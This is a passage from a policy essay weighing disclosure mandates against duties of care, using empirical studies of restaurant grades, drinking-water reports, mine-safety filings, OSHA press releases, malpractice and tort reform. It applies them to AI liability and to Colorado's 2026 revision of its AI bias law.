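| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties largely unaffected by the outbreak. Their hospital data began in 1995, too late to show the outbreak building up. Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found the same benefit there.

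Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the model. It used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison and assumed that outside Los Angeles these disorders and food poisoning followed the same trend. But food poisoning was falling there while the other disorders were rising. Correcting this reduced the estimated benefit of the grades. The benefit disappeared when they also compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbors, or kept the statewide comparison but added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

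Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in an article with the same title. They confirmed that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Such spillovers can't explain why illness was already falling in those counties before 1998, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of them.

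The grades may still have prevented some illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues said that the better research designs could miss even a substantial effect. They did not reexamine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. The Los Angeles evidence therefore suggests that restaurants changed what they did, but it no longer shows that fewer people got sick.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, also found that publicity affected both diners and restaurants. Posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced diners' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive a second one.

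Voluntary publication may achieve less. Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to post their grades, and they posted them after only 57.6% of inspections, according to The Regulatory Review. Nearly half of the restaurants that did not post had earned an A, so diners could infer very little from a missing grade. This is contrary to the theory of unraveling, which predicts that the best restaurants will always disclose.

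### Drinking-water reports

Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to report every year on the contaminants in their water and on any drinking-water standards they broke. Small suppliers can make the report available on request or publish it locally, while those serving 10,000 people or more must mail it to customers.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, compared Massachusetts water suppliers that had to mail their reports to customers with smaller ones that did not, using data on 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the rule reduced the larger suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Before the rule, large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years.

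Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) found a similar effect nationally in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, which covered 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier that had to publish its report with a similar one serving 500 people or fewer, which only had to provide the report on request. Publication reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they could observe. They could not confidently establish much additional effect from mailing the report or posting it online.

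The suppliers that had to publish averaged only about one health violation every eight years to begin with, so a one-third reduction means about one fewer per supplier every 24 years. Across the roughly 21,000 suppliers above the size threshold, that is almost 900 fewer recorded violations a year.

It isn't clear why publication had this effect. Lost sales probably don't explain it, because customers can't switch water companies and drink only a tiny part of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead thought the Massachusetts suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted that the suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because the state already required them to monitor and report violations. But in the national data, the effect did not vary with customers' income, education or politics, which counts against the political explanation. Baker and colleagues think suppliers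 most likely found better ways to prevent violations, but they have no data on suppliers' internal practices to test this.

Fewer violations don't always mean cleaner water. A supplier could kill more bacteria by using more disinfectant, which leaves by-products that may cause cancer, but Baker and colleagues found no increase in violations for those by-products. A supplier could also avoid recording violations by choosing when and where to take samples. Earlier research found this behavior in Massachusetts, but Baker and colleagues could not check for it nationally because the evidence is in paper files. They also relied on a federal database that correctly records only about 76% of health violations, according to government auditors.

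### Mine-safety records in financial filings

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. Mining companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must now list their mines' serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company has four business days to report it in a separate filing.

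The same records had been on a government website since 2000, but few people visited it, and assembling a company's record from the separate entries for its mines took some work. The law is therefore an unusual test of whether putting public information in front of a more powerful audience helps.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't. After the disclosure law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell 11% more at the SEC filers' mines, and injuries fell 13% more. The fall in injuries is especially informative because a company could reduce citations by fixing only what inspectors look for.

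Public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on large, well-known companies than on private ones, even without the filings. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine-safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to it in the same way. Their safety records had also followed similar trends from 2000 until the 2010 law.

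The pressure seems to have come from investors. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when companies reported an imminent danger. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, fund ownership fell more than twice as much when the danger appeared in a filing as when it appeared only on the government website.

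Coal mines covered by the disclosure law produced less per hour of work, which raised their labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This drop in productivity is what one would expect if the mines were taking more care over safety, and it means the law cost companies more than the expense of the paperwork.

### Press releases about workplace violations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 American states but can't inspect most workplaces. It and its state counterparts visited fewer than 1% of them in 2016. In May 2009, OSHA's regional offices began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, though some offices already had such a policy. When inspectors fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the local newspaper covered it the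 same day.

The cutoff works almost like a random experiment, because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used it to study how other employers reacted to a press release. When a penalty was just above the cutoff rather than just below it, workplaces in the same sector within about three miles later committed 73% fewer violations (American Economic Association, *Regulation by Shaming*, 2020). By comparison, earlier research cited in Johnson's 2017 draft found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Serious accidents also became less common near the publicized workplaces.

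Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The 2017 draft conservatively estimated at least 40, so the number is uncertain, but by either estimate publicity would take far fewer resources than the equivalent inspections. In a 2022 presentation of the research, also called *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson reported improvements up to 50 kilometers away, with larger improvements where local newspapers were strong.

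After OSHA press releases, employers improved substantially where unions were strong, even if their own workers had no union, and not at all where unions were weak. Johnson attributes the difference to workers using the news to demand safer conditions, which they can do only if they have bargaining power. If the publicity had worked only by making employers more afraid of OSHA's existing fines, both groups should have improved. Areas with strong unions differ from other areas in many ways, so this evidence is less secure than the comparison around the cutoff.

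OSHA's policy isn't legally a disclosure mandate, because the agency published the information itself rather than requiring employers to do so. It tests the value of publicity without the risk that a company will word its own bad news so that nobody notices.

### Food labels and recipes

Food labels, by contrast, report what a product contains whether or not it breaks a rule. Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies of food labeling from 11 countries, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Only six measured whether manufacturers changed their recipes. In those six, labeling reduced the trans fat in products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *What Kind of Impact Does Food Labeling Have on Consumption?* (2019). Labeling had no significant effect on total calories or saturated fat.

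When a manufacturer removes trans fat from a food, even shoppers who never read labels eat less of it. But six studies is a small sample, and trans fat was the only ingredient that labeling changed much. Manufacturers may have been able to replace it without making food less appealing, whereas cutting calories or saturated fat may change what people like about a food. If so, publication works best when improving a product doesn't make it less appealing, and a duty would still be necessary when it does.

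### Pollution figures and surgeons' report cards

American manufacturers' early promises to cut toxic pollution went as high as 90%, according to The Regulatory Review, but promises don't show that pollution fell. The figures that factories have had to report under a 1986 law are also hard to interpret, because factories calculate their own releases. A lower figure may mean that a factory pollutes less or that it has changed how it estimates its pollution. The release reports alone offer no outside check, unlike the mine study, in which government inspectors counted the violations and a separate fall in injuries supported the result.

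Accurate figures can also mislead if a firm controls whom it serves. According to Ho and colleagues, Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick patients, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 very sick patients, the published rate falls to 1%, although the operations are no safer and the people who most needed surgery have to go elsewhere. Statisticians can adjust for how sick patients are, but only to the extent that the records show it.

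After Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, published ratings of dialysis centers, death rates fell at the centers with bad ratings, although patients did not leave them. The Regulatory Review presents this as evidence that fear of looking bad is enough to change behavior. That may be true, but death rates could also have fallen because the centers took healthier patients, or because they had an unusually bad year before the ratings and then returned to normal.

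### Whether gaming proves that grades fail

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that firms can easily distort simple grades, and they point to San Diego, where a high share of restaurants had an A. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York.

An essay in The Regulatory Review replies that a firm games a grade only because the grade affects its business. No restaurant would manipulate its letter grade if nobody cared about it. On this view, the remedy is to keep publishing and measure better. Congress took that approach when it required rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles (SUVs) to become more accurate over time.

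The reply is right that firms have an incentive, but it is to get a good grade as cheaply as possible. Suppose an A is worth $20,000 a year to a restaurant, a thorough cleaning program costs $12,000, and tidying only what inspectors check costs $2,000. If both earn an A, the restaurant will choose the tidying, and diners will be no safer. If inspectors check more carefully, so that only the full program earns an A, the restaurant will pay for it. Gaming is therefore evidence that a firm cares about its grade, but not that the grade reduces harm.

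Any rule that depends on measurement can be gamed, whether the result goes to a regulator or to the public. A water supplier that times its samples to miss contamination avoids a legal penalty as well as a bad report, so gaming isn't a reason to prefer duties of care over transparency mandates.

### What the successful policies have in common

Most of the policies that changed firms' behavior used a measure simple enough to compare across firms, such as a letter grade or a count of violations. Government inspectors produced that measure for restaurants, mines and workplaces. Each policy also seems to have informed someone who could hurt the firm, although nobody has established who that was for the water suppliers.

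| What became public | Who measured it | Who could put pressure on the firm | Legal standard behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | Minimum hygiene standards |
| Water reports | Suppliers, who also report to the state | Unclear, perhaps customers as voters | Limits on about 90 contaminants |
| Mine-safety filings | Federal inspectors | Investors | Federal mine-safety law |
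| Workplace press releases | Federal inspectors | Workers, where unions are strong | Workplace safety standards |
| Trans fat on food labels | Manufacturers | Shoppers | None necessary, since the label states an amount |

Inspection makes these policies more expensive than they look. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, increasing its food safety budget by about 19%. A law that only requires companies to describe themselves costs the government much less, but it lacks the independent measurement behind most of these results.

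The last column of the table matters most for deciding whether disclosure can replace a duty. The water reports, mine filings and press releases all publicized breaches of an existing safety rule. These rules already specified how much bacteria is too much and which mining practices are illegal, so a company could not defend itself by saying that reasonable people disagree about what is safe. Inspectors or regulators could also punish violations.

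The comparison groups had to obey the same rules. Mines with private owners were still subject to federal safety law, the smallest water suppliers still had to meet the contaminant limits, and employers fined $39,000 had still been penalized for breaking the law. These studies therefore measure how much publicity adds to a duty. None tests publicity without a duty, so they provide strong evidence that disclosure complements a duty well, but almost none that it can replace one. Bennear and Olmstead drew the same conclusion about water: disclosure "complements, but does not supplant" existing pollution rules.

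Trans fat labels are not the only exception. Baker and colleagues cite a study in which electric utilities moved away from fossil fuels once they had to disclose how they generated their power, especially if they served mainly households. Carmakers began to measure rollover risk and adopted industry standards to reduce it once they had to disclose the risk. In each case, companies had to publish a clear number that they knew how to improve and that customers might care about. Publication can evidently change a product without a legal limit, at least under those conditions.

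These policies mostly protected the firms' own customers or workers. Pollution mainly harms people outside those groups, and the evidence on pollution disclosure is less consistent. The utilities did change their fuels, but the factories' toxic-release figures are hard to trust.

A close copy of OSHA's policy for the logistics company's hiring software would need a regulator that tests the tool, a law that defines when its scores are discriminatory, and a fine large enough to make news. Requiring the company to post a description of the software would copy only the publicity part of OSHA's policy.

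## Evidence on whether duties of care reduce harm

Publicity has worked best when backed by a safety rule, so it matters how well such rules work. A duty of care can fail at as many points as a notice can. For the duty to reduce harm, an injured person has to discover that someone's carelessness hurt her, then sue and win. Companies have to expect such lawsuits and take more care, and the extra care has to prevent injuries. Most of the evidence comes from laws that made suing harder. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping people safe, injuries should have risen after those laws took effect.

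### Patients who cannot sue their doctors

An American service member who receives careless treatment at a military hospital cannot sue. Her civilian husband can sue the same hospital, and she could sue if she were treated at a civilian hospital under contract to the military. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit changes medical care. They compared service members' care in the two kinds of hospital, then made the same comparison for patients who can sue at either, to account for differences between the hospitals that are unrelated to lawsuits. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many service members to places where they could sue.

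*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing than patients who could. There was no evidence that they died or returned to the hospital more often.

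Liability therefore changed what doctors did without measurably helping patients. The extra tests seem to have protected doctors from lawsuits more than patients from illness. An AI company might respond to a duty of care similarly, by running tests that look good in court but find few dangers. But Frakes and Gruber call their evidence only "suggestive". Service members are healthier than most patients, so careless treatment may be less likely to kill them. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, which may change how they respond to the threat of lawsuits.

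Studies of other hospitals have mostly reached similar results. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 of them. Fifteen of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics found no link with liability risk, as did all seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, objected that the review combined subtle legal changes with other measures of liability, which could hide a real effect. It added that doctors often don't fully understand the law and don't respond to actual differences in their risk of being sued. Duties of care can therefore have much the same weakness as disclosure rules, which depend on customers reading the notices.

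In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review more than 100 findings on laws that limit malpractice suits. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally do not leave patients worse off, but warn that a study can find no effect simply because its estimates are imprecise. A hospital association funded their work.

One exception they list, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), linked the caps to more preventable injuries in hospitals. An earlier version of the study compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps, according to Engstrom's (2015) Jotwell review, *Big Data and Deterrence*. The increase was gradual, and most of the mistakes were not serious enough to kill, so studies that counted only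 deaths or stopped soon after the law changed could have missed it. But Zabinski and Black had to count injuries from billing records, and they acknowledged that something else might have changed in those five states.

Engstrom found the result surprising because malpractice law punishes carelessness so rarely. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid, so fewer than two in every 100 negligent injuries lead to a payment. In the earlier example of the $2 million precaution, a firm under a negligence rule no longer gained from taking the precaution if the firm had to pay damages in only 40% of cases. Doctors also carry insurance, and a careless doctor's premium usually doesn't rise after a claim.

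Changing the standard of care that the law expects of doctors may matter more than changing the damages they pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, studied states that changed this standard. They found signs that treatment improved when the law began to expect better clinical practice, and no sign that it got worse after caps on damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, with fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications. Areas that already provided good care showed no detectable change.

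### Drivers under no-fault insurance

Traffic accidents are a better test than medical injuries of whether liability prevents harm to third parties, because drivers can injure strangers, while patients have chosen their doctors. Third-party harm is the hardest kind to prevent through disclosure.

Under no-fault insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for her injuries, whoever caused the crash. Most no-fault states let victims sue only if their losses or injuries pass some threshold, so a careless driver is less likely to face a lawsuit. Sixteen American states had adopted such a system by 1975, but most made insurance compulsory at the same time. Being insured can also make drivers less careful, so either change could have caused a rise in deaths that followed both.

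*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) separated the effect of limiting liability from that of requiring insurance. It used data from 1970 to 1998 to compare no-fault states with states that required insurance but left victims free to sue. No-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if applied nationwide. Deaths also rose more in states that blocked more lawsuits, as one would expect if liability made people drive more carefully.

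There are reasons to doubt the estimate. When Cohen and Dehejia kept only the years close to each law's adoption, to guard against slow changes unrelated to insurance, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the effect was false, because they had far fewer observations. Some earlier researchers had found that no-fault laws increased deaths, others that they reduced them, and others that they made no difference. Cohen and Dehejia attribute the disagreement to a failure to separate no-fault rules from compulsory insurance. Twelve years later, after nearly a dozen studies, Engstrom still called the evidence on car accidents mixed.

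Cohen and Dehejia also found that deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage-point rise in the share of drivers with insurance. This fits the earlier prediction that insurance weakens care when insurers can't check their customers' precautions.

### Accidental deaths after tort reform

Since the 1980s, American states have passed many laws, known as *tort reforms*, that limit lawsuits or damages. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) examined how eight kinds of reform related to deaths from falls, poisoning, drowning, fires and other non-vehicle accidents. The paper estimated that the reforms from 1981 to 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

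Their explanation is that many of the people and companies that victims sue, such as doctors and makers of medicines and safety equipment, reduce risk for a living. Liability raises their prices or drives them out of business, so people go without protection. One step in this argument has some support. Courtemanche and Garuccio find that damage caps increased the supply of doctors in some settings, but not all.

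The estimate depends heavily on whether the analysis lets each state's death rate follow its own trend. Death rates were already rising or falling at different speeds in different states, and reforms could look successful in a state that was becoming safer anyway. Rubin and Shepherd checked for this by including separate state trends. The table shows the five reforms with the clearest effects in their main analysis.

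| Reform | Change in deaths, main analysis | Change in deaths, allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% (weak evidence) |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% (could be chance) |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% (could be chance) |
| Limits on interest owed before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% (could be chance) |
| Deducting victims' insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% (significant) |

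Most of the evidence that tort reform saves lives disappears once the analysis allows for trends. The clearest remaining effect is a rise in deaths after states adopted the rule that courts reduce damages by what a victim's own insurance has paid. Under that rule, the person who injured her may owe nothing. Rubin and Shepherd nonetheless describe their results as robust.

Rubin and Shepherd's work on road accidents also points in the opposite direction. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006) estimated that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more deaths. The difference fits their theory, because a careless driver is not selling anyone protection. It suggests that liability does more good against people who create danger than against people who sell safety. Some AI companies do both. For example, a model that helps diagnose disease can also help someone write a computer worm.

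Who has to pay damages may matter as much as the amount. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect all her damages from any responsible party, even one that was only slightly at fault. Many states have changed this rule so that minor contributors owe only a limited share. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that accidental deaths fell after such reforms, and they think this was because potential injurers took more care. Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect from the same reforms. The disagreement matters for AI because a harmful decision often involves both a developer and a deployer, and a rule that lets one leave the other to pay the damages could weaken both companies' reasons to be careful.

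Liability is also an expensive way to prevent accidents. Rubin and Shepherd cite estimates that up to 54% of spending in the American tort system goes to costs and fees, and that only 22% compensates victims for economic losses. A disclosure rule that prevented somewhat less harm might still be preferable if it cost much less to run.

### Laws that make companies plan

A risk-management duty doesn't depend on victims suing. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes such duties from two older kinds of rule. A technology-based rule tells a company what equipment or method to use, and a performance-based rule sets a result it must reach. Management-based regulation requires the company to study its own operations and plan how to reduce the risks, but lets it choose the plan.

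A technology-based rule might forbid the logistics company's hiring software from scoring career gaps. A performance-based rule might limit the difference between men's and women's scores. A management-based rule would require the company to look for sources of bias and write down what it will do about them.

Coglianese and Lazer draw on cases from food safety, industrial safety and pollution to argue that planning rules can work well when companies differ a lot and regulators have trouble measuring results. Both conditions often hold for AI. But planning rules also require regulators to get involved at several stages of a company's work and to judge the quality of its management when people disagree about what good management is. A law that only requires a plan, without funding anyone to review it, leaves out much of what they describe.

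The best numerical evidence comes from factories. During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and set goals for reducing the risk. The states did not specify how much pollution to cut or how to cut it. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those under a planning law with the rest. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

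This study bears directly on whether disclosure can replace a duty. All the plants came from the federal register of toxic releases, so even those without a planning law had to publish their figures. Bennear therefore measured what a duty adds when disclosure is already required, unlike the studies of mines and water suppliers, which measured the effect of adding disclosure to an existing duty. If publishing the figures had already led factories to make every worthwhile improvement, the planning laws would have achieved nothing more.

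The weakness is again that factories estimate their own releases. Their switch to cleaner production makes a real improvement more likely, but they report the switch themselves too. A first review also tends to find the cheap fixes, so a factory's early progress is a poor guide to its later progress.

### The case for negligence in AI

No comparable evidence exists yet for AI developers, so the debate over their liability is mostly about how the law should work. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main form of liability for companies that build *foundation models*, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. One such model can write software, advise a patient and run a customer-service desk, and its abilities keep changing. Ramakrishnan argues that a general standard of reasonable care can cover a model across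 its different uses, while rules written for products fit some of those uses badly. For example, a company might cause harm with a model that it uses only internally and has never sold.

Many legal scholars would prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a model is worth $20 million to society but earns its developer only $4 million, and that it causes an expected $5 million of harm even with every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it, and society would miss a net gain of $15 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing and would release the model. But Shavell showed that negligence can cause the opposite mistake, too much risky activity. Which mistake is worse depends on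 how much of a model's benefit and harm falls on people other than its developer, and both are hard to estimate for a new model.

The first of Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes to negligence law would widen the duty of care beyond injury to people and property. A developer could owe damages for economic or emotional injury if its model behaved in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as tricking a user out of her savings. The change would probably not help the woman whom the hiring software ranked low because of her career gap, since nobody set out to wrong her and the software did nothing that resembles fraud or cruelty.

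The second change is a *malfunction doctrine*, similar to one that already exists in product liability. Normally, a victim has to show what the company did carelessly, which is very hard if the mistake lies somewhere in months of training and testing. Under the new doctrine, she could take her case to a jury without that proof if the model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect. The jury could still decide that the company had been careful. Victims would depend less on a company's internal records, so a company would gain less by not keeping any.

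Even so, Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough, because lawsuits would give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, whatever the liability rules. Medicine may have the same problem, since Engstrom reports that many experts believe malpractice suits make doctors hide their mistakes. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation as well, with officials or neutral experts who can check that developers are looking for dangers and dealing with them.

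### Lawsuits over chatbots

Courts have only begun to apply these ideas to chatbots. Ramakrishnan counts *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* among the first major batch of injury suits over foundation models. In *Garcia*, a federal court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in 2025. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the company was careless or that its chatbot caused the injury. The *Raine* plaintiffs filed their complaint in a California state court in August 2025, and other plaintiffs sued the same two companies over the next few months.

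Lawsuits like these could make chatbots safer long before any verdict, because a company may add safeguards as soon as it faces a claim. But it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the duty of care. The events that lead to lawsuits also bring press coverage, and legislatures have started to pass liability laws aimed at the same harms, including suicides that families blame on chatbots. The mine-safety study could compare mines covered by the new law with mines that weren't, but chatbot companies that sell across the United States have no such comparison group.

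### Objections to liability for AI

Critics say that nobody knows what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that the law is unclear, especially when a criminal misuses a model. A developer usually escapes liability for misuse it could not have foreseen, but judges can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly. Some courts have protected gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, and states could easily disagree about AI in the same way. But many AI companies publicly acknowledge that criminals could misuse their models, which makes it harder for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. Courts also look to industry standards and safety statutes, so the duty should become clearer as those develop. The results on doctors suggest that clarifying the duty is worthwhile, because care improved when the law required better practice.

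Proving causation is a harder problem. In one example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. A malfunction doctrine wouldn't help her, because she would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to identify the system that harmed her. A risk-management duty avoids this problem, and a requirement to keep logs or report incidents might provide the missing evidence connecting the system to the harm.

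Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that a special duty for AI would leave the market to a few big firms, because large companies can afford the testing, audits, lawyers and insurance it requires, but start-ups and nonprofits often can't. The objection is strongest against fixed requirements, such as a yearly review that costs about the same for a company of any size. It is weaker against ordinary negligence, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it prevents, so a small firm with a low-risk product has less to do. Lawmakers can also limit a duty to the few companies that build the most capable models. Disclosure also costs money, as the apparent rise in interest rates after the Truth in Lending Act suggests.

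Lyons also expects liability to discourage companies from using AI where it could do the most good. Engineers can examine and fix a biased program more easily than anyone can test or correct a manager's hidden prejudice. If the logistics company drops its software for fear of lawsuits and goes back to managers who distrust career gaps even more, applicants are worse off. Rubin and Shepherd propose the same mechanism for medicines and safety equipment. The seriousness of the problem depends on whether the software is fairer than the managers, which a company is unlikely to know unless it has tested both. A law that held human and automated decisions to the same standard would remove much of the problem, because the company could not escape liability by going back to its managers.

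Lyons recommends something close to this. He praises Utah, which requires companies to tell consumers in some settings that they are dealing with generative AI and doesn't accept the use of AI as an excuse for breaking consumer law. So even this critic of AI duties doesn't propose disclosure alone. Utah's disclosure requirement adds to general laws against discrimination, fraud and negligence, which also impose duties.

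Finally, Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a lawsuit can take several years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment. AI models change within months, so a ruling may describe careful practice for a kind of system that nobody uses any longer. But they also point out that the prospect of a long and costly case can itself push a company to be careful.

### Real duties and ideal ones

Most of these studies compare more liability with less, rather than a duty with no duty. Where damages are capped, doctors can still lose a lawsuit, and most would try not to harm patients even if they couldn't. Drivers who don't fear a lawsuit may still drive carefully to avoid a crash. The studies therefore measure what extra liability adds to other reasons to be careful. Liability has more room to reduce harm from frontier AI, because its developers face much lighter safety regulation than doctors do.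 A large developer that pays damages out of its own funds would also have a stronger incentive to avoid them than an insured doctor does. But patients at least know who treated them, while people harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved.

Duties with specific requirements have shown more encouraging results. Treatment seems to have improved when the law raised clinical standards, factories polluted less when they had to plan, and credit card customers saved billions when Congress limited fees. Changes to the potential damages for negligence have had weaker and more disputed effects, except perhaps on road safety.

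The duty in Colorado's 2024 law included some specific requirements, such as impact assessments and yearly reviews, and the attorney general could have enforced it without waiting for a victim to sue. The evidence from factories suggests that enforcing this duty would have reduced bias more than a notice does, though it doesn't show how much more. If the law had imposed only a general duty of reasonable care and left rejected applicants to enforce it themselves, Colorado would have given up much less by replacing it.

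## How AI statutes divide disclosure from duty

Colorado repealed its duty of care before it took effect, so the duty's effects can't be measured, but comparing the old and new laws shows what the state gave up. California and New York similarly favored disclosure over duty for the most capable AI models, while the European Union requires developers of such models to reduce risks as well as report them.

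### What Colorado repealed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave "reasonable care" more specific content than the phrase suggests. An employer's risk-management program had to name the principles, procedures and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The program also had to be reasonable given the company's size and recognized standards such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The impact assessment had to analyze whether the system posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and describe what the employer had done about it. An employer that discovered actual discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

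These requirements partly answer the objection that nobody knows what reasonable care means for AI. Because fixed costs burden small firms most, the law also exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the program and the assessment if they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any assessment the developer had given them. The logistics company would not have qualified at any size, because its software learned from the company's own past hires.

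The duty also had weaknesses. The law presumed that an employer had used reasonable care if it completed the required steps. The attorney general could demand an impact assessment, but the public could not obtain it from the state under Colorado's open-records law. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Enforcement would have depended largely on how many assessments that office had the staff to read.

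| | 2024 law (repealed) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Not required |
| Risk program and impact assessment | Deployers | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible, with a description of the system | A prominent public posting is enough |
| Account of an adverse decision | The principal reasons, and how the system contributed | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
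| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Discrimination the company discovers | Report to the attorney general | No report |
| Public statement on managing discrimination risk | Developers and deployers | Not required |

As the table shows, Colorado cut disclosure along with the duty. Under the 2024 law, the woman with the career gap was entitled to the principal reasons for her rejection, so she might have learned that the gap had counted against her. Under the 2026 law, the company has to describe the decision and the software's part in it. If she asks for more, it must give her the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The company could provide all of this without mentioning career gaps.

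The new law does go further in a few places. A human reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. The definition of the technology is also wider. It can include a simple program that checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). But the law exempts health-care providers from most of its requirements outside employment, and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms.

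### Who pressed for the change

Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry had wanted Colorado's 2024 AI law revised ever since Polis signed it because they worried it would hold back innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In May 2025, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, three members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027, according to a court complaint by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026). Legislators could not agree on amendments that year and only postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026.

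Polis then convened a working group. In March 2026, he released a framework that dropped requirements for bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk, and relied on notices instead. His office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it. The legislature adopted the framework largely intact, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

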